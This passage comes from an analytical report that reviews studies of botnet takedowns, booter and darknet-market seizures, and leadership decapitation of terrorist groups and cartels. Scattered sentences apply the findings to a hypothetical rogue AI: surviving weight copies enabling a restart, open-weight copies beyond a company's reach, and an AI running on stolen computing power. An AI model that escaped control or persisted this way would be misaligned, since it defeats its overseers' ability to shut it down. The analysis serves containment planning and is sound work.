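Later that spring, Operation Endgame targeted Qakbot again. *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware* (Riehle, 2025) lists Qakbot and TrickBot among seven kinds of malware neutralised by the operation, which took down about 300 servers in total. Spamhaus (2025), an organisation that tracks spam and malware, says that neither was active at the time. If so, Qakbot had already become inactive while the person accused of running it was still free.

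### Conficker

Conficker, first detected in November 2008, was a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer without anyone opening a file. It exploited a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed the month before, but about 30% of Windows computers still lacked the fix in January 2009. Estimates of its size went as high as 15 million machines, and nearly everyone involved put it above five million. These figures come from The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011). The US Department of Homeland Security commissioned the study, which draws on interviews with 15 of the defenders.

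Conficker had no fixed control server for police to seize. Each day the infected machines looked for instructions at a new set of domain names. Defenders had to register or block all of that day's names, because the author needed only one to reach the machines.

This was possible because internet addresses of this kind come from a limited number of registries, the organisations that issue names ending in .com, .org or a country's own code. In early 2009, Microsoft, the registries, antivirus companies, academics and ICANN, which coordinates the naming system, formed the Conficker Working Group without an official sponsor. The group began by blocking 250 addresses a day. Conficker's author responded with a version that used 50,000 a day, spread over more than 100 countries, and the group had less than three weeks to get registries around the world to block those too.

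It largely succeeded. The Rendon Group credits the cooperation of ICANN and the national registries, without which the defenders could have done little. There was no central server to seize, so the defenders had in effect targeted the botnet's supply of domain names. But more than a hundred separate organisations controlled that supply, each with its own rules, and persuading them all to act every day was much harder than seizing a machine.

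Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) report in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* that small errors by defenders on two occasions in March 2009 let the attackers reach part of the Conficker botnet and install a new version on nearly a million computers. In April the attackers used that version to install a program that sold fake antivirus software for $50 to $100, and close to a million people bought it.

The defenders also had to keep blocking addresses after they succeeded, because Conficker's operators could regain control if they stopped. The security firm FireEye had earlier used the same approach against Srizbi, a botnet that sent spam. It kept Srizbi's operators out for about two weeks, then ran short of money, and they regained control. The Conficker defenders were still blocking addresses when The Rendon Group completed its study in June 2010.

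Throughout this time the computers remained infected, and Chapman (2011), in *Headless Conficker worm lives in computers*, described the worm as living on without its controller. A year after it appeared, between five and thirteen million machines still carried its early versions. The defenders could record the infected machines through the Conficker sinkhole, but they could not easily send them a removal file like the one police later used against Emotet, because the author had protected the machines against orders from anyone else. Members of the Working Group considered it their biggest success that they had kept control from the author and their biggest failure that they had not cleaned the machines, though some doubted that complete cleaning had ever been realistic.

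In 2011, the FBI and police in several other countries arrested people associated with the fake antivirus scheme, which had taken in $72 million. Nobody had publicly identified Conficker's author by the time The Rendon Group finished its interviews, despite a $250,000 reward from Microsoft. The attackers had essentially abandoned the botnet years before Asghari and colleagues published their study.

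### Six years of Conficker cleanup

Asghari and colleagues used Conficker, an abandoned botnet, to measure how fast people clean infected computers. Because the attackers had gone, the long decline in infections mainly reflected cleaning and the replacement of old machines. In most botnets, the number of infections also depends on what the attackers do.

The researchers examined whether national anti-botnet centres helped in 62 countries. These centres collect data on infected computers, pass it to internet providers so that the providers can warn their customers, and help those customers remove the malware. The data for the study came from the Conficker sinkhole, which between February 2009 and September 2014 recorded every attempt by an infected machine to get instructions.

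Infected machines were hard to count because the sinkhole recorded network addresses. A German provider typically gave a customer a new address every 24 hours, while a Dutch customer could keep one for months. Over a week, one infected computer in Germany might look like seven. The researchers instead used the average number of addresses seen per hour. This misses computers that are switched off but allows a fair comparison of how quickly infections fell in different countries.

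In every country the infections grew, levelled off and then declined by a roughly constant percentage. After the peak, the researchers described the number of infected machines as

bots(t) = H e^(−γ(t − t_P))

where H is the number at the peak, t_P is the week of the peak and γ is the weekly rate of decline. The median γ was 0.009, which means that infections fell by 37% a year. In slow countries they fell by 23% a year and in the fastest by more than 50%. At the median rate, it takes about 77 weeks for half the infections to disappear and almost five years for 90% to do so.

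Conficker infections reached their peaks mostly around the end of 2010, when the Working Group had been keeping the worm's author from controlling it for well over a year. Conficker could spread without commands from its author, and it went on infecting new machines until few vulnerable ones were left.

Conficker did not decline significantly faster in countries with anti-botnet centres than in the others. The p-value was 0.54, so a difference at least that large would appear about half the time even if the centres had no effect. This doesn't rule out a modest benefit, since only about seven of the 62 countries had such a programme. Staff at the German centre also said that much of the country's response to Conficker came before the centre opened in 2010.

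Asghari and colleagues found that the centres had been aimed at the right networks, because most infected machines were on the networks of consumer internet providers, which the centres worked with. In Germany the share was 89% in 2010 and 82% in 2013. But in the Netherlands it fell from 72% to 37%, so Dutch consumer providers cleaned up faster than other networks there, possibly because the two largest had been running their own programmes.

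People involved in the German and Dutch programmes said that providers received the Conficker data. The providers may have ignored it because the botnet no longer seemed dangerous. Asghari and colleagues considered this a mistake, since a computer still infected with Conficker is probably vulnerable to other malware. They compared data from the Conficker and GameOver Zeus sinkholes over six weeks in late 2014 and found that 15% of the GameOver Zeus addresses also appeared in the Conficker data. The overlap fell to 6% under a stricter, day-by-day comparison.

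National wealth and habits explained more of the difference in infections between countries than the centres did. Countries with better-developed information technology and less unlicensed software had lower infection peaks. Cleanup seemed to be slower than the ordinary replacement of computers running Windows XP, and nearly a million machines were still infected after six years.

### GameOver Zeus

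GameOver Zeus, which emerged in 2011, stole banking details and used them to send victims' money abroad. US officials said its operators took more than $100 million (Kopytoff, 2014, *Hacker ring dismantled after stealing $100 million*). According to the law firm Hunton, security researchers estimated that the botnet included between 500,000 and one million computers, about a quarter of them in the United States.

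Its control was decentralised. Another law firm, Alston & Bird, explains that any infected computer could pass instructions to the others. The criminals also had supporting infrastructure in half a dozen countries. Seizing one server or cleaning one computer would have left the rest able to pass on orders.

The defenders therefore acted on several parts of the network together. In an operation announced on June 2, 2014, the FBI and police from at least nine other countries moved against the infrastructure and redirected infected computers to substitute servers. Companies helped analyse the malware and fix the weaknesses it exploited. In a speech announcing the operation, officials said its success had depended heavily on close coordination with foreign police (U.S. Department of Justice, 2014). In a separate action announced the same day, authorities also seized the control servers of the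 Cryptolocker ransomware.

As far as the official accounts show, nobody sent a removal file to the computers infected with GameOver Zeus. Computerworld reported that a court order let the FBI collect the network addresses of machines that contacted the substitute servers and share them with security agencies and companies that could help the owners. The FBI did not look at what was on the computers. That left individual providers and owners to clean the machines, which had been a slow process with Conficker.

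About six months later, many machines were still infected. The GameOver Zeus sinkhole recorded close to 1.9 million addresses in the six weeks that Asghari and colleagues examined. That is more than the earlier estimate of the botnet's total size, but one computer can appear under several addresses, so it does not mean that the botnet had grown.

Prosecutors charged Evgeniy Bogachev, a 30-year-old Russian, as the mastermind of GameOver Zeus, but he was still at large when they announced the operation against it. The attackers did not give up immediately. Asghari and colleagues wrote in 2015 that the operation was more a "tug of war" than a definitive takedown, because attackers can regain machines in a sinkhole if they find a way to reconnect to them.

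Defenders have since repeated the approach. *23-Year-Old Sality P2P Botnet Disrupted* (Arghire, 2026) reports that an international police operation in September 2026 disrupted Sality, a botnet with no central server, by interfering with the links between infected machines and taking down the sites that supplied them with software.

### How the four cases compare

| Botnet | Control | Infected machines | People behind it | Afterwards |
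|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet | Several hundred servers run by one group | Police removed Emotet after three months | Two arrests, alleged leader still sought in 2024 | Returned after nine and a half months |
| Qakbot | Central servers and a control panel | FBI removed Qakbot from those it could reach | Alleged leader charged in 2025, believed to be in Russia | Small campaign after three and a half months, inactive by May 2025 |
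| Conficker | No fixed server | Nearly a million still infected after six years | Arrests in a connected fraud scheme | Attackers abandoned it |
| GameOver Zeus | No single centre | Left to owners and providers to clean | Alleged leader charged in 2014, then at large | Attackers and defenders competed for control |

Infected computers in the two botnets with central servers, Emotet and Qakbot, were designed to accept updates from those servers. Police who took over the servers could therefore cut off the operators and also send the computers a final update that removed the malware. An AI company has a similar advantage over agents whose software it can update, but it cannot send updates to copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers.

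Whether a botnet came back did not depend on whether its machines had been cleaned, though. Emotet returned after police had removed it from infected machines, while Conficker's makers never resumed using it even though millions of machines were still infected. Emotet probably returned because its operators were still free, had the software or could rewrite it, and had a partner with access to other computers. Malware is like the weights of an AI model in that a single surviving copy is enough to start again.

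Four cases are too few to establish that rule. Conficker's author also seems to have stayed free but did not rebuild, and nobody knows why. The Rendon Group reports several theories from the defenders, including that publicity scared the author off and that the author was waiting. Qakbot's alleged leader had the freedom and experience to rebuild, but apparently found it easier to attack companies without a botnet.

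Security researchers often describe takedowns as temporary, and Emotet's lasted nine and a half months. It still had some value, because ransomware groups lost their preferred supplier and Emotet's operators had to start again with a small network. The benefit was partly offset by other criminals' use of BazarLoader and IcedID in the meantime.

Qakbot's ransom figures give a rough idea of how much an interruption might save. Ransomware attacks that used Qakbot brought in about $58 million in ransoms over 18 months, or about $3.2 million a month. If those attacks had stopped completely for the three and a half months before Qakbot reappeared, victims would have saved about $11 million in ransoms, plus the cost of the disruption the attacks would have caused. The real saving was probably smaller because the criminals had other tools. But the December campaign was small, so Qakbot's contribution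 to ransomware stayed low for longer than three and a half months.

Conficker's interruption lasted longest. After the lapse in March and the fake antivirus scheme in April 2009, the attackers did not regain control of the botnet in the more than five years that the sinkhole data cover. Most of the damage that people feared, such as large attacks on internet infrastructure, never happened, although the defenders can't be sure how much of it they prevented. Cutting off the attackers without cleaning the infected machines would be much less reassuring if those machines ran copies of an AI model, which can keep working without orders.

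The nine and a half months Emotet took to recover are also a poor estimate of how long a rogue AI would take, because much of the delay may have had human causes. The operator had lost colleagues and, according to AdvIntel, restarted only after customers urged it.

A botnet that has been silent for years can become active again. The Hacker News' *Retadup Worm Resurfaces 7 Years After Takedown to Spread CoffeeLoader Malware* (2026) reported in November that servers belonging to the Retadup botnet were again distributing malware, seven years after defenders had taken it down.

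## Studies that compare many online takedowns

Opinions about takedowns depend partly on which ones people remember. Robert Lemos's Dark Reading article *In the Fight Against Cybercrime, Takedowns Are Only Temporary* describes the returns of Emotet and TrickBot, but also mentions Necurs, a botnet that largely disappeared in March 2020 after Microsoft and Bitsight led an operation against it. Botnets that return cause new attacks and get new coverage, so a list of famous cases will contain too many failures. Announcements made on the day of a takedown have the opposite bias and make takedowns look too successful. Manos Antonakakis, who led the 2014 USENIX discussion session *Revisiting Takedowns*, started from the premise that only a handful of takedowns could be evaluated objectively and judged successful.

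Even an accurate history of one network can miss displacement, the movement of activity to another place, supplier or method. In 2008, internet companies cut off McColo, a hosting provider that several botnets used, and spam fell by as much as two thirds. *Beheading Hydras* (Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues, 2013) recounts that spam returned to normal as the botnets moved to other hosts. McColo never came back, so someone who looked only at McColo would have counted the shutdown as a complete success. The more informative studies measure all the attacks or sales in a market before and after police act.

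### How much of a botnet a takedown removes

Infected computers usually find their control server by looking up a domain name. Nadji and colleagues examined whether three takedowns, all of which began with lawsuits by Microsoft, had covered all the names that mattered. They started from the names the defenders had targeted, then searched a large North American internet provider's records for other names that had pointed to the same machines. They also ran samples of the malware to see which names it tried.

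For each takedown, they compared median daily lookups over 14 days for the related names they found and the names the defenders had dealt with. A ratio of 1 means the related names received as many lookups as the others. A much higher ratio suggests the takedown missed a large part of the infrastructure.

| Takedown | Ratio for names linked to known malware | Ratio for names with a bad reputation |
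|---|---|---|
| Kelihos, 2011 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Zeus, 2012 | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| 3322.org, 2012 | 13.8 | 19.0 |

The second column of ratios probably overstates the gaps, because a disreputable domain name on the same machine may belong to another criminal. By the stricter measure, the takedowns of Kelihos and Zeus were fairly complete, while the one against 3322.org, a domain service used by the Nitol botnet, missed most of the traffic. Yet new versions of Kelihos appeared soon after its takedown. Nadji and colleagues think the malware's backup way to communicate may have helped it return. Their 14-day window is long enough to measure how thorough a takedown was, but too short to measure how long the effect lasted.

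They also examined 45 botnets that were active in April 2013 and concluded that defenders could probably disable 42 of them through domain names alone. Of those 42, 25 had no backup and 17 had a fixed list of spare names, which defenders could also block. But this only works if the people who run the domain name system cooperate. The operators of Mariposa, a botnet of about 600,000 machines, got some of their names back by bribing a registrar, a company that sells domain names.

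### Police action against attack-for-hire services

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month, and many buyers are young people who want to knock opponents out of online games. Researchers can count many of these attacks with honeypots, which are decoy machines that attackers try to use. Because honeypots pick up attacks from many sellers, researchers can tell whether customers stopped buying attacks after a takedown or switched to another seller.

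*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) modelled the weekly number of attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for a rising trend and seasonal effects such as school holidays. It found five periods when attacks were significantly lower than the model predicted, each beginning close to a known event.

| Event | Fall in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| The hacking forum HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
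| A court sentences a man linked to the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| A court sentences one of the makers of the Mirai botnet, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 booter domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

Multiplying the size of each fall in attacks by its duration gives a rough estimate of how many attacks each takedown prevented. The HackForums closure prevented about four weeks' worth, the FBI operation about three, and the Webstresser seizure less than one. The two broad disruptions therefore prevented several times as many attacks as the removal of the biggest single seller.

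Collier and colleagues looked for dips in attacks first and then matched them to events. Their timeline has about 15 events, so some matches could be coincidences, and they are cautious about cause and effect. Differences between countries make the link more convincing for the Webstresser takedown. Attacks fell in the United States and several European countries but not significantly in Russia. In the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, attacks rose by 146% for four weeks, probably in revenge.

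The FBI operation also concentrated the market by closing two of the three largest booters. The survivor ended up with about 60% of the attacks that booters reported. Collier and colleagues expected that an action against it would be especially disruptive, so the takedown had moved the market closer to having a chokepoint. Webstresser may have been a minor chokepoint too, because several smaller booters disappeared along with it. They probably resold its attacks and so depended on it, much as many AI agents can depend on one hosted model.

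Police tried again on a larger scale in December 2022, when the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. In May 2023 it seized 13 more domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which it had already targeted in December. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied the effects using four sets of attack data, visits to the seized sites, and messages between users.

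Of the 48 booters in the first round, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 in the second round came back, after a median of 42 hours. Most used a slightly different web address. Their customers were slower to return, and the reopened sites from the first round had 80–90% fewer visits than the originals.

The total number of attacks recovered much better than those sites did. Vu and colleagues estimated that attacks fell by 20–40% after the first round, for six weeks at most. They found no significant fall after the second round. New booters may have replaced the lost ones, and two large booters that accounted for over half of the self-reported attacks survived both rounds.

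Even the six-week fall may not have been entirely due to the police. Attacks often decline around Christmas, so Vu and colleagues also estimated the change at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. Their model uses logarithms, so a coefficient c corresponds to a change of e^c − 1. For example, a coefficient of −0.50 is a fall of 39%. The following comparison converts all their coefficients to percentage changes.

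| Source of data | Christmas 2022, with seizures | Christmas 2021, without |
|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch honeypots | −39% | −37% |
| AmpPot honeypots | −43% | +24%, not significant |
| Alerts from customers of the company Netscout | −16% | −18% |
| Booters' own reports | −13% | −9%, not significant |

The Netscout figures cover only the type of traffic that booters mostly use. In two of the four sources, attacks fell about as much in the year without a takedown. Vu and colleagues still think the seizures probably contributed, because only the 2022 drop was significant in all four sources. But they treat their estimate as an upper limit.

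### Closures of darknet markets

Darknet markets are websites that hide the identities of their users and mostly sell drugs. Operation Onymous, an international police action in November 2014, closed several of them. *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?* (Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, 2017) studied five large markets for 41 weeks before the operation and 21 weeks after it. Police closed three of the five, leaving Agora and Evolution open.

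Sales, estimated from customer reviews, fell for about nine weeks, even on the two markets that police had not touched. Sales then rose well above their previous level. The number of active dealers almost recovered within about a month, and prices did not go up. The data were too patchy for a formal time-series test, so these results describe trends and can't separate the effect of the operation from other changes.

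Displacement explains less of the recovery than one might expect. Among dealers who had sold only on the closed markets, 6% were selling on Agora or Evolution, the two surviving markets, after four weeks, and 8% after twelve. Among dealers already on those two markets, 81% were still selling after twelve weeks. Some of the missing dealers may have returned under new names, which Décary-Hétu and Giommoni could not detect. If they did not, newcomers and surviving dealers rebuilt the trade without them. Trying to catch every old dealer would have little effect on a market that recovers this way.

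After Operation Onymous, Evolution's share of sales grew to about 72%. Evolution later closed too, but not because of a police raid. *The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions*, a time-series analysis of 39 markets between 2013 and 2015, estimated that 627 vendors were lost immediately after the operation and 910 after Evolution closed. Losing one market with most of the trade was more disruptive than losing several smaller ones. As with the booters, a takedown had concentrated activity in one place, so the next closure could do more damage.

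In July 2017, police tried to undermine trust between buyers and sellers. The FBI took down AlphaBay, the largest market, without announcing it. Many of its users moved to a smaller market, Hansa, which Dutch police had secretly taken over. They ran it for 27 days, collecting information about its users, then closed it and announced the operation.

In *Lost in the Dream?*, van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018) traced the histories of 220 vendors who joined another market, Dream Market, that July and August. About half had previously sold on AlphaBay alone, 8% on both AlphaBay and Hansa, and 2% on Hansa alone. The other 40% had no traceable history. Among the 131 with a known past, about a third had changed their username, their encryption key or both. A vendor who gives up an old identity also loses the reputation attached to it, so van Wegberg and Verburgh took these changes as a sign that the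 Hansa operation had frightened people more than an ordinary takedown would.

This is plausible, but the comparison is weak. Hansa was much smaller than AlphaBay, so fewer of its vendors would have turned up on Dream Market anyway. Some of the 40% may have been real beginners, and the analysis doesn't show how many vendors without a history joined in a normal month.

### Operation Endgame and Lumma Stealer

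All of these data sets end by September 2023, before the largest recent campaigns. Operation Endgame, the police campaign that disrupted Pikabot in May 2024, has since targeted the same kinds of criminal services several more times. Europol announced that a round in November 2025 took down or disrupted more than 1,000 servers, compared with about 300 in May 2025. These totals measure police activity and are weak evidence of how much crime it prevented, especially since some of the malware targeted in May 2025 was already inactive.

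Lumma Stealer was a program that stole passwords and other data, and its developers rented it to criminals. In May 2025, Microsoft and law enforcement agencies seized or blocked about 2,300 of its domains. In the two months before, Microsoft had found more than 394,000 infected Windows computers. Trend Micro, which sees attempted infections among its customers, reported that the number of targeted accounts returned to its usual level during June and July.

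Lumma's activity fell again in September 2025, after unknown people published personal details of its alleged operators. If the exposure caused this second fall, it hurt Lumma more than losing 2,300 domains had. But Trend Micro reported that customers were moving to competing programs, so the exposure may have done little for victims. The counts come from one company and cover only the first few months after the takedown, so they don't establish whether Lumma's decline lasted.

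### What makes an effect last

Collier and colleagues provide the best evidence that broad actions have longer effects than narrow ones. They found effects of 10 and 13 weeks for two broad actions, compared with three weeks for Webstresser. But this compares only three events, and the even broader seizures of December 2022 had an effect for six weeks at most. Kelihos also came back after a nearly complete takedown. These studies can measure how much police removed, but they only suggest that removing more makes the effect last longer.

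The second round of takedowns against booters is the clearest test of whether repetition helps, and it had no measurable effect. But it was much smaller than the first round and came almost five months later, although the booters needed only about two days to recover. Repeated takedowns work only if they remove services faster than they return, and this campaign was far too slow for that. Vu and colleagues suggest that the first round had already driven out the less committed operators, or that more rounds were needed. Recovery may also get faster. Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise* (2026) describes a criminal with eight infected computers whose servers had become easy to replace with AI help.

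**Arrests.** Police usually arrested people and seized sites in the same operation, so the studies cannot separate the two effects. Collier and colleagues say it is unclear whether a takedown needs arrests to work, though an operator in custody can't reopen a site. They found no consistent effect from publicised court cases. The fall in attacks after the Mirai sentencing was large, but it varied greatly between countries and coincided with other disruptions.

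The most convincing evidence about customers' trust comes from an advertising campaign. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google ads warning young people in the UK who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on UK targets stopped growing, while attacks on US targets grew faster than before. The United States serves as a comparison group, which the studies of worldwide seizures lack. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, but attacks on UK targets began growing again within a few months of its end.

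That result is about whether people are willing to start buying attacks, and the evidence that existing customers lose trust after a takedown is more indirect. After the first round of seizures in December 2022, weekly messages on the seized booters' Telegram channels fell from about 1,000 to 300 over two months, and the reopened sites lost most of their visitors. The total number of attacks recovered anyway, so the loss of trust seems to have hurt particular sellers more than the market.

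A booter relies on its customers to pay for its servers, so losing them matters. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the customers who had used PayPal to pay the booter vDOS switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. vDOS probably remained profitable, however. A rogue AI could be vulnerable in the same way if it sold services to pay for its computing power, but not if it ran on stolen computing power and had no customers.

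## Studies of armed and criminal groups that lost their leaders

A government that kills or captures the head of an armed group is treating one person as a chokepoint. Researchers have compared hundreds of these "leadership decapitations" to see whether the groups fall apart, carry on or regenerate. Three large studies published between 2009 and 2012 reached different conclusions, partly because they counted different outcomes in different kinds of group.

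### Evidence that most groups survive

The political scientist Jenna Jordan collected 298 incidents between 1945 and 2004 in which terrorist groups lost a top leader or someone ranked just below. She counted an incident as a success if the group was then inactive for two years. Only 17% were successes, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads*.

Jordan also found that 53% of groups that had lost a leader fell apart, compared with 70% of groups that had not. The figures appear in *Can al-Qaida Survive Bin Ladin's Death?*, an article Jordan wrote for the Combating Terrorism Center after US forces killed Bin Ladin in May 2011. A group's age was the best predictor of whether it would survive losing a leader. Groups under ten years old were the most likely to collapse, while groups active for more than 40 years always survived. Removing the leader also rarely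 worked against groups with more than 500 members. Religious and separatist groups were harder to destabilise than groups with a political ideology such as Marxism.

Jordan concluded that removing a leader could even prolong a group's life. The comparison only weakly supports this, because a group has to last a while before anyone can catch its leader. If 50 of 100 groups break up within a year and the other 50 last for decades, police will probably never catch the leaders of the short-lived groups but will eventually catch most of the others. Even if losing a leader makes no difference, nearly all the groups that never lost one will then have collapsed, and many that did will still be active. Sorting groups by age, as Jordan did, removes some of this bias but probably not all of it.

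### A higher risk of ending each year

Price (2012), in *Targeting Top Terrorists*, avoided most of that problem by studying how long groups last. He examined 207 terrorist groups from 65 countries that were active between 1970 and 2008, including 204 cases in which a top leader was killed or captured. He normally included a group only if it had carried out at least four attacks, one of them fatal, and he counted it as ended after two years without an attack.

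Price used a survival model, a method that medical researchers use to test whether a treatment changes how long patients live. It estimates a hazard rate, which is roughly the chance that a group still active today will end in the coming year:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline risk at age t, x describes the group's circumstances, such as whether it has lost its leader, and β measures how much each circumstance affects the risk. The model treats a group as decapitated only from the year it lost its leader.

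Groups that had lost a leader were 3.6 to 6.7 times more likely to end, depending on whether Price assumed the effect lasted one year, two years or indefinitely. If an ordinary group has a 4% chance of ending in a given year, losing its leader would raise this to between 14% and 27%. After two years at that higher risk, between 54% and 73% of such groups would still be active. Jordan (2012), in *Article Review 15*, says that about 30% of Price's groups ended within two years of losing their leader. Jordan argues that when a group ends ten years after the loss, something else may have caused it.

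The effect was strongest in young groups. When the model accounts for age, losing a leader multiplies the risk by e^(2.17 − 0.073t), where t is the group's age in years. The multiplier is almost 9 for a new group, about 4 after ten years and about 2 after twenty, though Price thought the effect might have disappeared by then. Price's article defines t as age in one place and as years since the loss in another, but its advice that governments should strike early depends on t being age.

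Killing a leader and capturing one had statistically similar effects. Groups were also more likely to end after a leader resigned or was expelled, which suggests that leaders are hard to replace however they leave.

### Comparing hits with near misses

Neither of these studies shows that losing a leader caused the group to end. Governments often catch leaders at turning points, when either side may already be about to win. Johnston (2012), in *Does Decapitation Work?*, tried to address this problem by comparing successful attempts to remove insurgent leaders with failed ones. A government chooses when to strike, but luck often determines whether the strike succeeds. In 1916, for example, a team sent to kill the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa poisoned his coffee. He reportedly drank at least half of it and became only slightly ill.

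Comparing successful attempts to remove a leader with failed ones is closer to an experiment than comparing groups that lost a leader with groups nobody attacked. In the failed attempts, the government was just as determined to remove the leader, at a similar point in a war, but the leader survived. Economists had already used this design to study assassinations of national leaders.

Johnston found 118 attempts to remove guerrilla leaders in 90 wars between 1975 and 2003, of which 46 (39%) succeeded. If luck decided which attempts succeeded, the wars with successful attempts should have looked like the wars with failed ones beforehand. Johnston compared the two groups on democracy, national wealth, population, army size, terrain and distance from the capital. Only population differed noticeably (p = 0.07).

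The estimated effect is the difference in outcomes between years with a hit and years with only misses, after adjusting for the decade and the number of attempts. The table below also gives the results after further adjusting for region and type of attempt, and shows the coefficients for deaths and attacks as percentage changes.

| Outcome in the year of the attempt | Basic comparison | Adjusted for region and type of attempt |
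|---|---|---|
| The war ends | +27 percentage points | +26 percentage points |
| The government wins | +32 percentage points | +31 percentage points |
| Deaths in the conflict | −54%, not significant | −86% |
| Insurgent attacks | +24%, not significant | −52% |

The results for how wars end are fairly convincing because they hardly change with the adjustments, which affect the results for violence much more. A war in the sample had only about a 9% chance of ending in any given year. Adding 27 points raises that to roughly one in three, so most wars outlasted the year in which the insurgents lost their leader.

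Success depended partly on the type of attempt. Raids and sweeps removed the leader 64% of the time, compared with 29% for bombings, and a government that can raid a leader's camp may already be close to winning. But controlling for the type of attempt barely changed the results for ending or winning a war, so this probably explains little of the effect.

The gap could also have arisen because failed attempts backfired. To test this, Johnston compared years that had attempts with similar years that had none. Successful attempts raised the chance of the war ending by 28 percentage points, while failed attempts had no clear effect. This comparison is less reliable because Johnston could match years only on characteristics he had measured.

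All these outcomes are from the same year as the attempt, so they are weak evidence about whether a group can regenerate later. The JVP, a communist group in Sri Lanka, rose up in 1971 after the authorities had captured its leader, Rohana Wijeweera, and quickly lost. It launched another uprising in 1987, which a study of 1971 alone would have missed, and lost that one soon after the authorities captured Wijeweera again.

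### Why the answers differ

Jordan's, Price's and Johnston's measures can give different but accurate descriptions of the same case. Suppose a group loses its leader, carries out half as many attacks from then on and dissolves six years later. By Jordan's two-year test, the removal failed. In Price's study, the group's end could count as a lasting effect of losing its leader. Johnston's method would record a fall in attacks but no end to the war that year.

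The choice of groups affects the results just as much. In Price's data, groups that had lost a leader were more likely to have ended by 2008 than groups that had not, which is the opposite of what Jordan found.

| Members | Ended, leader killed or captured | Ended, leader never killed or captured |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 36 of 37 (97%) | 8 of 11 (73%) |
| 100–999 | 39 of 63 (62%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |
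| 1,000–10,000 | 14 of 25 (56%) | 13 of 27 (48%) |
| More than 10,000 | 4 of 6 (67%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| All groups | 93 of 131 (71%) | 44 of 76 (58%) |

Price left out most groups that committed only one or two attacks. Such groups often disappear before anyone catches their leader, so including them raises the collapse rate among groups that never lost a leader. The table also helps explain why Jordan and Price disagree about size. Almost all the smallest groups ended after losing a leader, as Jordan would predict, but many small groups that kept their leaders also ended. Price's models showed no significant difference between groups of different sizes.

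The studies may also disagree partly because they counted leaders of different ranks. Jordan's original data included people just below the top, whereas Price and Johnston counted only top leaders. Jordan later assembled a database of 1,276 cases between 1970 and 2016. According to a book review from NDU Press (2023), those data showed that removing top leaders reduced terrorist activity more than removing people one level below. Including deputies therefore probably made decapitation look less effective in Jordan's 2009 study.

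Jordan also objects that Johnston's main comparison includes only groups that a government tried to decapitate. A group that survived a failed attempt may have lost a leader at another time, and Johnston's data stop in 2003, before many strikes that did not destroy the groups they targeted. These objections limit how widely the results apply but do not explain why wars ended more often after successful attempts than after failed ones. Johnston's design provides the strongest evidence that removing a leader can make a difference, while Jordan's work is a better guide to how rarely removing one leader ends a group within two years.

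### Splintering after the capture of drug bosses

Price did not expect the results for terrorist groups to apply to drug cartels, because money attracts a steady supply of new leaders. Mexico's campaign against the cartels provides a large-scale test. President Felipe Calderón began a military campaign against drug-trafficking organisations in December 2006 and made their leaders a main target. In March 2009 the government published a list of its 37 most wanted traffickers. By January 2011, its forces had captured or killed 20 of them.

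Violence rose sharply over the same period, but that alone does not show that the captures caused it, because leaders may be easier to catch where their organisations are already fighting. *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico* (Calderón, Robles and colleagues, 2015) therefore compared each municipality where the authorities removed a leader with an artificial control, built from other municipalities to have a similar homicide trend before the removal. If homicides then rose in the real municipality but not in its control, the removal was a likely cause. The study used government counts of drug-related killings, which began in December 2006, and death certificates, which covered more than a decade before the campaign.

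Removing a top boss increased both killings between traffickers and homicides in the general population. The increase in killings between traffickers came mostly in the first six months, while the increase in other homicides lasted longer. Violence also spread to neighbouring municipalities, especially those on transport routes valuable for smuggling. Removing a lieutenant, who ran the business in one area, seemed to increase violence only in places on these routes.

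Calderón and colleagues suggest several reasons. Members may fight over who takes charge, and rivals may attack while the group is weak. Removing a boss also breaks the chain of command that disciplines local cells. A cell cut off from the long-distance drug trade may turn to kidnapping and extortion, which could explain why homicides outside the drug trade took longer to rise and stayed high. Traffickers may also retaliate against the state, but the researchers had too few recorded cases to measure this.

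Lindo and Padilla-Romo's *Kingpin Approaches to Fighting Crime and Community Violence* (2015) studied the same question independently, using the timing of leaders' captures and maps of where each organisation operated. According to a Cato Institute summary with the same title, homicides rose mainly among working-age men, the people most likely to be involved in the drug trade. Domestic violence and infant mortality did not change, which makes it less likely that the rise was part of a general social decline.

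Phillips's *How Does Leadership Decapitation Affect Violence?* (2015) explains why these results differ from those for political groups. Losing a leader weakens a criminal organisation, so violence may fall at first, but it rises again as the organisation splinters and new groups appear. Calderón and colleagues found more killings even in the first six months, so any early drop is probably brief or limited to certain kinds of removal. According to an overview by the Mexico Violence Resource Project, killing leaders leads to more violence than arresting them, and removing mid-level leaders may reduce violence for a short time. The overview also says that beyond a certain point, further splintering may not increase violence.

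A splinter group can also become a major organisation. The Jalisco New Generation Cartel formed in 2010, after Mexican forces killed a leader of the Sinaloa cartel. It later acquired rocket-propelled grenade launchers, and in 2015 it shot down a military helicopter. In February 2026, Mexican special forces killed its leader, Nemesio Oseguera Cervantes, known as El Mencho. Good Authority's *Taking out cartel leaders doesn't reduce drug flows or violence* (2026) describes a brief wave of retaliation before life returned to normal within days. Early analysis by the think tank InSight Crime suggested the cartel was still operating and could continue to expand.

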